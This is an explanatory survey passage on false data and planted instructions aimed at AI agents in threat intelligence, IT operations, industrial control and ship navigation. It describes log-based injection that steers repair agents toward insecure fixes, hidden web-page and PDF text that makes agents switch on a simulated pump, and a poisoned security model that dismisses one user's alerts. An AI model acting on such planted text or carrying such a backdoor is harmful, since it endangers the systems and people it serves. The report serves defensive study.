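The contradictions matter most here because anyone can create one by publishing a false report. Conflicting accounts of the same attack were the most common single problem for the general models, at 25.4%. The models also had trouble detecting false flags, which are attacks made to look like another group's work. GPT-5 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.53 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall. Indicators that attackers had deliberately reused explained under 3% of failures, but the cases came from existing benchmarks and reports, so this is weak evidence about a forger who sets out to fool the model.

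### Whether experts can recognise a fake report

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They then gave it the opening sentence of a real text and had it write the rest. In one result, the model misidentified a Chinese state hacking group as Russian and added partly true details.

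Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each labelled 28 real and 28 fake texts as true or fake, without looking anything up. They accepted 220 of the 280 fake texts and 206 of the 280 real ones as true, so 47.5% of their answers were correct, about what guessing would give. The paper also reports an accuracy of 36.8%, which contradicts its own counts. The professionals labelled 76% of all the texts true, so they were generally ready to believe what they read, and they showed no sign of being able to tell real texts from fake ones.

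Ranade and colleagues also gave one fake text about the SolarWinds hack, an attack through a software supplier, to a program that builds a searchable database from threat reports. When they asked the database which techniques the attackers had used, it returned two from genuine reports and two from the fake. This is only one example, but it shows how a false claim can be separated from its source when it enters a database. An analyst who ran the query would see all four techniques in the same format.

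In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) repeated the human test with a newer small model, which they trained on a single consumer graphics card. Ten analysts and 11 cybersecurity students judged 100 short texts, half of them generated. Their average accuracy was 49.95%, and nobody exceeded 65%. The generated texts were chosen for realism, so an average fake would probably have fooled fewer readers.

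Some language models did much better than the people on the same 100 texts:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 21 people (average) | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |
| Detector trained by Pietrzak and colleagues | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% |

The trained detector caught all 50 generated texts but also rejected 16 of the 50 real ones. It had been 98.5% accurate on test data similar to its training data, so a port that bought such a detector because of its published accuracy could end up rejecting about a third of its real reports.

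An agent deciding whether to act on a report needs to know whether it is true, and a detector of machine writing can't establish that. Ranade and colleagues asked their readers whether a text was true, while Pietrzak and colleagues asked who had written it. A person can write a false report, and an honest security company can use a language model to write up a real attack. The port can't tell from a report's style whether the maintenance firm's address is hostile. Ranade and colleagues did not let their readers consult other sources, as a working analyst could, so their 47.5% measures only what a reader can tell from the text alone.

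### Filters that look for the right topic

Many threat-intelligence systems first filter social media, blogs and forums for security-related posts. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested whether texts with no security content could pass such a filter by sounding technical. One example announces a software upgrade in the format of a vulnerability notice. GPT-4o wrote 11,074 of these texts, and three professionals removed the 1,340 that did not resemble security messages.

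Of the texts that the professionals had not rejected, a specialised filter accepted 97%, GPT-4o 75% and GPT-5-mini 68%. The specialised filter let through 85% of all 11,074 texts. GPT-4o failed to recognise most of the texts, although it had written them.

The filter's job is to judge a report's topic, so it should accept an invented vulnerability as readily as a real one. These rates therefore show how easily someone could fill an analyst's or agent's queue with noise, not whether a false report is believed. Facts have to be checked after this filter.

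The damage can last if the system learns from what it accepts. Shafee and colleagues added 9,402 of the accepted fakes to the specialised filter's training data in seven rounds, labelled as genuine. The filter's combined score for precision and recall was 0.93 after the first round, stayed above 0.90 until 4,500 fakes had been added, and ended at 0.57. By then nearly half the examples labelled as security-related were wrong. An attacker would need thousands of fakes to pass both the filter and the people who confirm its alerts, so this attack would be slow and conspicuous. A team would see the score fall if it retested the filter on a fixed set of trusted examples after each round.

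### A false cause in the logs

None of the experiments on fake reports let an agent act on what it had read. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, tested AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents that diagnose faults in online services and choose a repair.

The attacker in this study is an ordinary visitor to a public website, with no access to the system behind it and no knowledge of the agent. Because services often log part of a failed request, Pasquini and colleagues could use failed requests to plant telemetry entries that gave a false but plausible cause for the errors and suggested a matching repair. The failures also set off an alert, which started the agent's investigation. They call this "adversarial reward-hacking". The agent's task is to find a cause and a fix, and the planted entry contains both, with no further work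 needed.

The experiments tested the attack on three demonstration services (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site), in every combination with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations was run five times, and the agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

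| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| Untrusted software source | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 88% |

The hotel site recorded only the web addresses that visitors requested. This garbled the planted text, and the agents often ignored it. The online shop produced so much other telemetry that an agent was less likely to come across a planted entry. GPT-4.1, the newer model, more often noticed that the entries looked broken and contained advice that did not belong in a log. Even so, GPT-4.1 in the more elaborate of the two agent designs chose the harmful repair in 82% of trials. When that agent ran on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert, it chose the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials.

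Another language model, o4-mini, decided whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The error rate could still be up to about 14%, but that would not change the conclusion. The attack success rate counts repairs that the agent recommended as well as those it carried out, so where a person has to approve repairs, the damage would depend on whether that person approves them.

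The agent's explanation may not help the approver much, because it often included true details that the agent had found in the system, such as the exact version of the web server. These details were not in the planted text, and they made the false diagnosis look like the result of a real investigation.

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues tried ten ordinary planted instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous orders, each followed by one of the same repairs. They tested these with GPT-4o on the social network, the setting where their own attack worked best. None of the ten succeeded, and the agent reported an attack in just over half of the runs. This suggests that their own attack worked because of the false cause. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Shah's tests, where it refused an open override but followed a command that imitated company paperwork.

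The experiment does not fully separate false content from planted instructions, because each successful entry contained a recommended repair as well as a false cause. Pasquini and colleagues tested entries with only the repair, but none with only the false cause. An agent that read only the false cause might have devised a harmless fix, or it might have made the same change anyway. This matters for defence because a filter would have even less to detect in text that recommends nothing.

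### Injection filters and the sanitiser

Filters that look for planted instructions caught few of these entries. Pasquini and colleagues used three such filters to screen every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted entry, and DataSentinel, a research method, caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean lines, so a low false alarm rate does not show that a filter can catch planted entries.

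Pasquini and colleagues then built AIOpsShield, a sanitiser that removes text outsiders could have written from the telemetry, without trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, software sends a harmless marker through every input it can find and notes where the marker turns up in the telemetry, which shows the places outsiders can fill. At run time, the sanitiser replaces whatever is in those places with a neutral label such as "User 12", using the same label each time the same text appears. The agent can still see that one visitor caused 50 errors but can't read what the visitor wrote. Human engineers keep access to the original record.

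When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the sanitiser in place, none succeeded. The sanitiser did much better than the filters because removing the text works however the attacker words it. But they tested it only against the same attacks, and the software that looks for inputs is adapted from the tool that carried out those attacks. An input that this tool overlooks would therefore be missing from both the protection and the test. Pasquini and colleagues advise defenders to add any inputs they know about and to check the automatically written matching rules by hand. The sanitiser doesn't cover attackers who reach the agent some other way, such as through a malicious tool.

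Removing text could also make the agent worse at its job. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 twelve ordinary fault-finding tasks, three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 with it. That is reassuring, but the agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without the sanitiser, so those tasks could not have shown a loss. All twelve also came from two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. A service that crashes on one unusual customer name would be a harder test, because the sanitiser would delete the text the agent needs to diagnose the fault.

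The sanitiser also keeps the errors themselves, because they really happened. An attacker could therefore still make a healthy service look faulty and trigger an unnecessary repair, but could not choose which repair.

### Attackers with more access

Other researchers have given false signals to defence agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulated network and keeps those that earn a reward. These agents act on signals such as alerts and don't need to understand prose. Pasquini and colleagues describe two such studies. Molina-Markham and colleagues showed in 2021 that tampering with telemetry could indirectly poison a network-defence agent, and Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas showed in 2025 that false signals could influence the actions of similar agents. Both studies assume that the attacker is already inside the network with considerable privileges.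 They show that an intruder with that access can use a learned agent as a tool, which is a weaker result than showing that an outsider could take control of one.

An attacker can also supply a compromised model instead of tampering with the feeds. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team at a critical-infrastructure operator that keeps its data on site. The team downloads a version of its usual model that a third party has fine-tuned, because that version scores better on a security test, but it dismisses every alert about one particular user.

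Researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on about 1,000 artificial alerts. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a chosen user and labelled them as benign.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Share of the chosen user's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 18.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, no further training | 17.3% | 0% |
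| Llama, clean training | 96% | 20% |
| Qwen, clean training | 86% | 71% |
| Llama, poisoned training | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, poisoned training | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models look like an improvement and hide a perfect blind spot for the chosen user, but their figures fit equally well with models that called every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so such a model would score close to 85% and would also dismiss everything from the chosen user. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model had called every alert malicious and the poisoned ones had called every alert benign. The paper doesn't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question. Qwen also dismissed 71% of the chosen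 user's alerts after clean training, so poisoning accounts for only part of its failure.

The threat remains plausible. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite research by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. A team that reported accuracy separately for malicious and benign alerts would notice a model that dismissed every alert, but that check would miss a blind spot confined to one user.

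The studies assume very different kinds of access, and a success rate means little without it.

| Study | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Use a public website whose errors the agent reads |
| Shafee and colleagues, filter test | Post where the system collects its texts |
| Shafee and colleagues, retraining test | Also get thousands of fakes confirmed as genuine |
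| Molina-Markham and colleagues | Hold high privileges inside the network |
| Burbano and colleagues | Have partly compromised the network and be able to create or alter logs and alerts |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen | Supply a model that the defender installs |

### From computer services to plants

The attack by Pasquini and colleagues needs an agent, an interface that the public can use, and telemetry that records what the public sends. The port's berth-booking website, its customer accounts or any other service in the office network could meet all three conditions. The controller on tank 4 normally would not, because strangers have no reason to send it requests. A tank level is also a number, so it can't contain an explanation. The 90% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a plant agent would make a harmful adjustment.

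The tested agents also had unusual freedom, because they could issue general commands to the computers they looked after. An agent of the kind Vyas and colleagues describe chooses from a list of admissible actions, which would not include installing software from an untrusted source. Such a list offers less protection against permitted actions taken at the wrong time, such as starting a delivery into tank 4 when the tank is nearly full.

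In a plant, instruments can check the physical consequences of a claimed cause, which is usually not possible in a web service. If an agent reads that a blocked filter explains the low flow in a pipeline, it can check whether the pressure before the filter has risen before it accepts the explanation. This check fails if the same person can also falsify the gauge, as the attackers did at Natanz. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, the agents often chose the repair despite having some evidence against the false cause, so a plant would have to require the check rather than leave it to the model's judgement.

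The weakness most likely to carry over to industrial agents is the readiness to accept a suggested cause. Shift notes, maintenance requests and suppliers' messages also often contain suggested causes, and many of them are right. An agent that distrusted them all would ignore much of what experienced staff know about the plant. The sanitiser is poorly suited to this setting because it works only where outsiders' text is of little use for finding the fault.

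The results on threat reports apply more directly to the port, because its security team reads the same public reports as any other office and the experiments did not depend on what the reader's company does. It is untested whether an agent that accepts a false report would then block the address of the firm that maintains the pumps.

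## Trials and injection tests of agents connected to plant controls

A false reading or planted instruction can move a valve only if the agent that receives it controls the valve, or if somebody acts on the agent's advice. Operators can let an agent advise staff, propose actions for approval, or control equipment directly.

### What agents do in working plants

In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had built several autonomous control agents and put them into operation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents directly control the unit that removes acid gas from natural gas, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. The system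 was still under detailed evaluation at the time of the announcement.

These agents use reinforcement learning and are not language models, so false measurements could mislead them but planted instructions could not.

Another vendor, Honeywell, introduced Experion Cognition in June 2026 for autonomous control-room operations at the plastics producer Borouge International, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). A product launch shows what a vendor intends and is weaker evidence than a system in operation. The four agents in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, launched in September 2026, only give advice. They look for anomalies across thousands of instruments and help plant staff deal with them.

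In research systems, language models also send commands to equipment. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents receive events from a modular production line and return commands that software passes to the machines.

### An assistant that only reads

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a language model in a working plant, though the assistant it describes cannot control anything. The turbine maker GE Vernova, where Fu and Gabriel work, runs the assistant at two gas power plants to help engineers find out why an alarm sounded or a turbine shut itself down. The program in one turbine controller has more than 28,000 connected blocks, and tracing a shutdown signal back through them by hand can take hours.

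The language model has two tasks. If simple rules can't classify an engineer's question, the model assigns it to one of eight types or marks it as unsupported. After the search, the model explains the result in words. Between these steps, fixed software looks up the signal, asks the engineer to choose if a name fits several places, and follows the connections up to a set limit. The software also shows the engineer the connections it found, which the model cannot alter. The assistant can read the plant's alarms and historian but cannot write to the control system.

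An earlier version let the model plan the search. Fu and Gabriel compared it with the fixed-search version on 40 questions, running each question three times. The fixed search found exactly the same items in every run, while the planning model's results overlapped by only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed-search version also had a shorter median answer time (4.8 seconds, compared with 14.2) and a higher correctness score (94%, compared with 85%). The correctness scores are the weakest part of the comparison because software generated the questions and reference answers, and a language model graded the results.

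Fu and Gabriel's rule is to find the system that produced a document and take the data from there. They do not give sources numerical scores. At first they used an AI model to read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, the form in which engineers usually exchange it, but only 51% of the connections it extracted were correct. Controls engineers then told them that the engineering software could export the same structure as a data file, which loaded in under 10 seconds. The assistant now uses this export, and the team rebuilds the assistant's database from a new export whenever the control logic changes.

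The export shows which conditions could cause a shutdown, but engineers need measurements to establish which one did. In October 2025 a turbine shut down because a valve's measured position disagreed with its command. The historian recorded the command falling from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had apparently not moved.

That conclusion depends on the position sensor. If someone had falsified its readings, the historian would contain the same false figures and the engineers would look for a stuck valve. The exported control logic could also be out of date. If attackers changed a controller's program, as they did in the 2026 campaign against US facilities, an export made beforehand would still show the original program. Fu and Gabriel chose their sources for accuracy and did not test the assistant against falsified data. Because the assistant only advises,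 a false reading could do harm only by misleading an engineer.

### Agents that propose a recovery

The fault-recovery framework in the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues goes further, because software carries out an approved action without asking a person. The tutorial gave no performance figures. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on two simulated plants in *From Detection to Action*. One is a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps, where the agents choose which pumps and valves to switch on. The other is a chemical reactor, where they adjust the targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow.

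As in the tutorial, conventional monitoring software detects the fault, a language model proposes a response, and a validator approves or rejects it. In these tests, the validator approved a response only if a simulated copy of the plant with the same fault recovered in time and stayed within its safety limits. The limit was five attempts in the reactor tests, and a run that ended in the fixed safety procedure counted as a failure.

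Each of two small OpenAI models faced each fault ten times.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: blocked pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: reduced heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
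| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing unit, but its table lists only 50 runs per model. The ten fault-free runs that each model completed beforehand would account for the difference. In the runs with a fault, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50, or 82%, rather than the reported 85%.

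Ten runs per fault is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all ten runs about 5% of the time.

A model typically took 2 to 3 seconds per decision, and whole runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds. That is fast enough for tanks that fill over minutes, but Vyas and colleagues rule out using it for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

The validator was good at stopping bad proposals. When the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini kept proposing targets that failed in simulation until it ran out of attempts and the safety procedure took over. In most of the failed runs, therefore, the model could not find a solution but did not damage the simulated plant.

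### When the fault data are false

In all these tests, the fault report was assumed to be correct. Even in the faulty-sensor case, the monitoring software reported to the agents that a sensor had failed. That case therefore tested whether the agents would overreact to a sensor they knew was bad. GPT-4o-mini did, rerouting liquid when the normal route still worked.

When deposits reduce the reactor's cooling, the right response is to cut the inflow, which also cuts production. If somebody falsified the readings so that the monitoring software reported deposits in a clean reactor, the model would probably propose the same cut, and the simulation would approve it, as the digital twin did with the false level at tank 4. If the false readings instead hid a real fault, the recovery agents would never start.

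*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how a validator performs when it reads the same false data as the agent. The agent schedules maintenance using simulated aircraft-engine data from NASA. Prediction software uses the sensor readings to estimate a range for how many more cycles an engine will last. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. The validator applies a fixed rule to the same range, rejects any order that differs from the rule's result, and lets the model try once more.

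One attack planted a request for the wrong decision in a maintenance manual. The other made small changes to the sensor data that made engines appear, on average, 65 cycles closer to failure. Each figure in the table comes from 300 queries. The history check rejects an estimate of remaining life that is inconsistent with the engine's earlier estimates, because remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs.

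| Defence | Planted text succeeded | False sensor data led to a harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the prompt only | 29% | 54% |
| Validator | 0% | 88% |
| History check | 26% | 8% |
| Validator and history check | 0% | 12% |

The validator completely blocked the planted text because its rule doesn't use the manual, but it made the false sensor data more dangerous. In 102 of the 300 queries, the model on its own had ordered an inspection even though the false data called for immediate maintenance. An inspection does little harm, but the validator rejected it for breaking the rule, and the model ordered the unnecessary maintenance on its second try.

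The model's tendency not to follow the rule had accidentally protected it. Five open models broke the same rule in 41% to 65% of their first answers on clean data, mostly by choosing an inspection. An agent can also look robust because it ignores its data. Without the rule in its prompt, Qwen3-14B was never misled by the false readings, but it had given the same answer to all 300 clean queries.

The history check helped because it compared each new estimate with estimates from before the attack. But each accepted estimate became part of the history, so an attacker who knew the check's limits and moved the estimates gradually could still cause false alarms in up to 64% of the readings from healthy engines. Another attacker could set off the check. The agent then took no wrong actions, but 96% of decisions went to a person.

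*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) presents similar behaviour as a success, using data from a water-treatment testbed. When a forecast puts a tank above its critical level, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain it. Software subtracts each planned drainage from the forecast and chooses the option with the lowest peak.

Gopali and colleagues raised the level readings in 15 trials. They describe ten of these as sensor bias or sensor corruption, which would mean the water had not risen. The agent still drained the tank in three of the ten, and they count two of those as prevented overflows. The forecast came from the altered readings, so a false high level made draining look like the safe choice. At tank 4, the same error would make an agent pump out diesel even though the tank had plenty of room.

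A person who approves each action may not notice manipulated readings either. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested the explanations that such a person might read. Their controller tracked electricity demand in Germany, and a language model wrote one sentence to justify each action. For ten steps they raised the demand readings by 600 megawatts, which shifted the controller's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote ten explanations each, and none of the 30 mentioned that the readings might be wrong.

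The false offset was only one and a half times the controller's usual error, and each model saw a single step at a time. Raval and colleagues also told the models to concentrate on practical implications and leave out the mathematics. They tested no other offset and no simple statistical alarm for comparison, so the result doesn't show that language models miss larger errors, though it does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the data behind it are true.

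### A hidden instruction and a simulated pump

An independent researcher, veganmosfet, has shown that planted text can make an agent operate industrial equipment, at least in a mock-up. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple agent connected to imitation control software with four values: a pump's on/off switch, a flow, a tank level and an alarm. The agent could read and change these values and fetch web pages. Its instructions told it to prefer safe, read-only commands unless asked otherwise, and the tool for changing values carried a warning that it controlled real equipment. No person had to approve a change.

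The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page that contained an invisible instruction to switch on the pump. All six models switched it on.

| Model | What it took |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 Coder 30B, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2 | The same text for all four |
| GPT-4o | A new text |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another new text and more effort |

The researcher concluded that bigger models are harder to fool but still vulnerable. Size is only part of the explanation, because all four open models, from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters, followed the same planted instructions. OpenAI's training against such instructions may matter as much as size.

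The article doesn't report how many attempts each model received, so it shows that each failed at least once but not how often. The researcher expected to find reliable text for GPT-5 with more time, which suggests that the text that succeeded did not always work. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and OpenAI's newer models resist planted instructions much better in the company's own tests. The safeguards in this test were a general preference for reading over writing and a warning label, and neither stopped any of the six models from making the change.

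In an earlier test, described in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the researcher veganmosfet connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of Siemens control software through a publicly available connector. When asked to summarise an emailed PDF, the model wrote the summary but also issued a command to switch on a pump, because of hidden text in the PDF. The test included an approval step, but in the scenario the engineer had grown tired of confirming requests and had told the software always to accept them. The article's account of damaged machines and a disrupted factory is fiction and should not be counted as an incident.

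After that test, the researcher recommended read-only access by default, explicit confirmation of every action, and treating emails, documents and logs as hostile. The stricter advice after the six-model test was to remove every tool that lets the agent change a value, and to set the control software itself to refuse such changes. The second measure would still work if somebody later gave the agent a tool for changing values by mistake.

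GE Vernova's assistant already works without write access. Fault-recovery agents and the agents at Fadhili need write access to do their jobs, so their operators would have to limit them in other ways. Removing write access also does not prevent false advice, as the valve example at the gas plant shows.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these tests combined a real plant, an attacker and an agent with authority to act. Vyas and colleagues tested a validator without an attacker. The pump tests included an attacker but used imitation equipment and had no validator. Arunkumar and colleagues included both an attacker and a validator, but they used only engine data, not physical engines. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a working plant would succeed. They are more useful for finding weak designs, such as a validator that reads the same sensors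 as the agent it checks.

No case of a false feed steering a deployed industrial agent has turned up in published accounts of these systems. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few plants have publicly described agents with direct control, and much of what is known comes from vendors' announcements. GE Vernova's two sites do not allow usage data to leave the plant, so Fu and Gabriel could report only one replayed shutdown and no figures on how engineers use the assistant. A case would also become public only if someone discovered that the data were false. If an agent cut a reactor's inflow because of a falsified temperature, the plant's records would show a high temperature followed by a sensible response.

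## Tests of cross-checking for positions and sensor readings

A second source can help an agent catch a false temperature only if it reports before the agent acts. For both ships and plants, the available independent sources often report late or cover only part of the information an agent needs.

### Comparing a ship's broadcast with other evidence

Suppose the port's agent reads an AIS message that places a tanker 40 nautical miles out, making 10 knots. The port's radar times the echoes of its own pulses, so it depends neither on satellites nor on the ship's honesty. But it can see only as far as the horizon, which is roughly

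$$d \approx 4.1\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})\ \text{km}$$

for a radar $h_1$ metres and a ship $h_2$ metres above the water. With a 50-metre tower and a 20-metre tanker, that is about 47 km, or 26 nautical miles. The tanker comes into view nearly an hour and a half after the AIS message, with about two and a half hours still to sail. The agent could reserve a berth on the strength of AIS alone, but it should wait for the radar before it empties a storage tank to make room.

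Within that range, radar exposes GPS spoofing, self-spoofed positions and phantom tracks within seconds. It can also catch a shift of a few hundred metres, far below the 5 km limit that Raymaker and colleagues needed for their worldwide search. *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports that ships and shore stations already compare AIS with radar routinely, and that equipment standards govern how a display matches AIS contacts to radar echoes. Published detection rates are harder to find.

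A check must include size to catch a tanker that is using a fishing boat's identity. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) tested a maritime AI system that compares each contact with the signature it expects of that vessel and gives mismatches a lower score. The trials added one, three or five false contacts per scenario. The design assumes that radar echoes are very hard to fake, because imitating an oil tanker would require an echo that matches one. That assumption is reasonable for a forger on shore, but the check would not help if two tankers of the same size swapped identities.

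Satellite images cover the open sea but arrive hours or days later. Bjorn Bergman used them to expose every false warship track he could compare with an image, but he could make that comparison for only about one suspect ship in seven. The images are better suited to investigating a ship's past movements than to making immediate decisions about berths.

Radio direction-finding checks each AIS message as it arrives by comparing the bearing of the signal with the bearing of the position in the message. If the measured bearing is accurate to 2 degrees, the uncertainty at 40 km is about 1.4 km to either side. A single station cannot detect a false position that lies in the same direction as the real ship, but bearings from two stations can be combined into a position. A phantom track inserted into an internet feed produces no radio signal, so a port with a receiver within range can detect that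 too.

The crew can compare GPS with the depth under the keel and with the ship's own motion. Depth helps where the seabed varies and the chart is good, but over a flat bottom a position 5 km away may show the same depth. Inertial instruments measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but their errors accumulate, by roughly a nautical mile an hour for a good unit. Most merchant ships instead combine a compass with a log that measures speed through the water. The log doesn't detect currents, so a one-knot current also adds a nautical mile of error every hour. A spoofer who shifts the position more slowly than that could stay hidden, just as the patient attacker stays under the CUSUM allowance. The port gets these readings only if the crew sends them, and a dishonest crew would not.

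| Check | Spoofed receiver | Self-spoofed position | Borrowed identity | Phantom track | Delay and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port radar | Yes | Yes | Only if the sizes differ | Yes | Seconds, to about 47 km in the example |
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Only if the sizes differ | Yes | Hours to days, with gaps |
| Direction-finding | Unless the bearing matches | Unless the bearing matches | No | Usually | Seconds, within radio range |
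| Depth and motion on board | If the shift is fast or large | No | No | No | Minutes to hours, own ship only |
| Signed satellite data | In part | No | No | No | Under a minute, with a suitable receiver |
| Signed AIS | No | No | Unless the owner shares the key | Yes | Seconds, but no ships are required to have it |

Receivers can also check the satellite signal itself. Raymaker and colleagues list angle-of-arrival filtering among existing techniques. Real signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while those from a single counterfeit transmitter all arrive from one direction.

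### What a signature proves

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, opened a free authentication service for civilian users in July 2025. Each satellite broadcasts orbit and clock data that a receiver uses to work out where the satellite was when it sent the signal. The service adds short codes computed from these data with a secret key, then publishes the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the data and codes, checks that the key belongs to a chain that begins with a digitally signed key, and recomputes the codes to see whether they match. Because the key is published after the codes, a forger cannot use it to produce valid codes in time.

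A matching code proves that the orbit and clock data came unaltered from Galileo, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. Because a receiver computes its position from signal travel times, somebody who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can still shift that position, although this is harder than inventing signals freely. The civilian GPS signals that most ships use carry no such codes, so a receiver that falls back on unauthenticated GPS whenever the Galileo check fails would gain little from the service. A ship reporting every 2 to 10 seconds would also send between 3 and 15 AIS messages before its receiver could check the first.

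AIS has no counterpart to this service. According to Levy and colleagues, the international standard defines no cryptographic authentication, and neither the IMO nor the standards bodies require any. One obstacle is the size of a digital signature. An AIS report fits in one 256-bit time slot, of which 168 bits carry the message. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, so a signed report would need about three slots. The two AIS channels together have 4,500 slots a minute, enough for 750 ships in one area that each report every 10 seconds. If every report were signed, the channels would have room for only about 250 ships.

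Proposals avoid this problem with shorter codes, or by sending signatures in separate messages that older equipment can ignore. A newer maritime data system that includes AIS has more capacity. Managing keys is harder, because somebody would have to issue, replace and revoke them for ships of every flag, many of which are offline for long periods. Old and new transponders would also have to work side by side for years, during which a port could not reject unsigned messages without rejecting some from legitimate ships.

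Signed AIS would stop strangers from broadcasting a fake warship or using a tanker's identification number. But a signature proves only that the key holder sent the message and that nobody altered it, so the crew of the Pirop could have signed its frozen position as easily as its real one. Signed satellite navigation data don't prevent this either, because someone on board can replace the correct position after the ship's receiver authenticates it and before the transponder broadcasts it.

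A sealed transponder with its own built-in receiver would make it harder for a ship's owner to falsify its position. Levy and colleagues note that the simpler transponders on many small boats use an internal GPS receiver and resist spoofing somewhat better, though not completely. The owner would still have the sealed unit, however, and could block its antenna or feed it false signals. A port therefore has to check a dishonest ship's reported position against a source the ship does not control, such as radar.

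### Positions without satellites

eLoran, a modernised version of a Second World War navigation system, sends powerful long-wave signals from stations on land. A receiver needs at least three stations for a position. Because the signals are much stronger than those from satellites and use a very different frequency, interference over a wide area is harder, though each network covers only one region.

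According to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026), Loran-type services still operate in China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Kim (2026), in *South Korea to install 3 navigation stations*, reports that South Korea's Oceans Ministry announced three more stations on the eastern and southern coasts on 1 December 2026. The announcement gives no sites, schedule or budget, and ships will need a suitable receiver. The existing chain has three transmitters, so losing one would leave too few for a position. An article in RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026) counts 78 ships affected this year by disruption that Seoul blames on North Korea. RNTF also notes that some of the existing transmitters run at only 50 to 100 kilowatts, while some older ones in Japan reached 4 megawatts.

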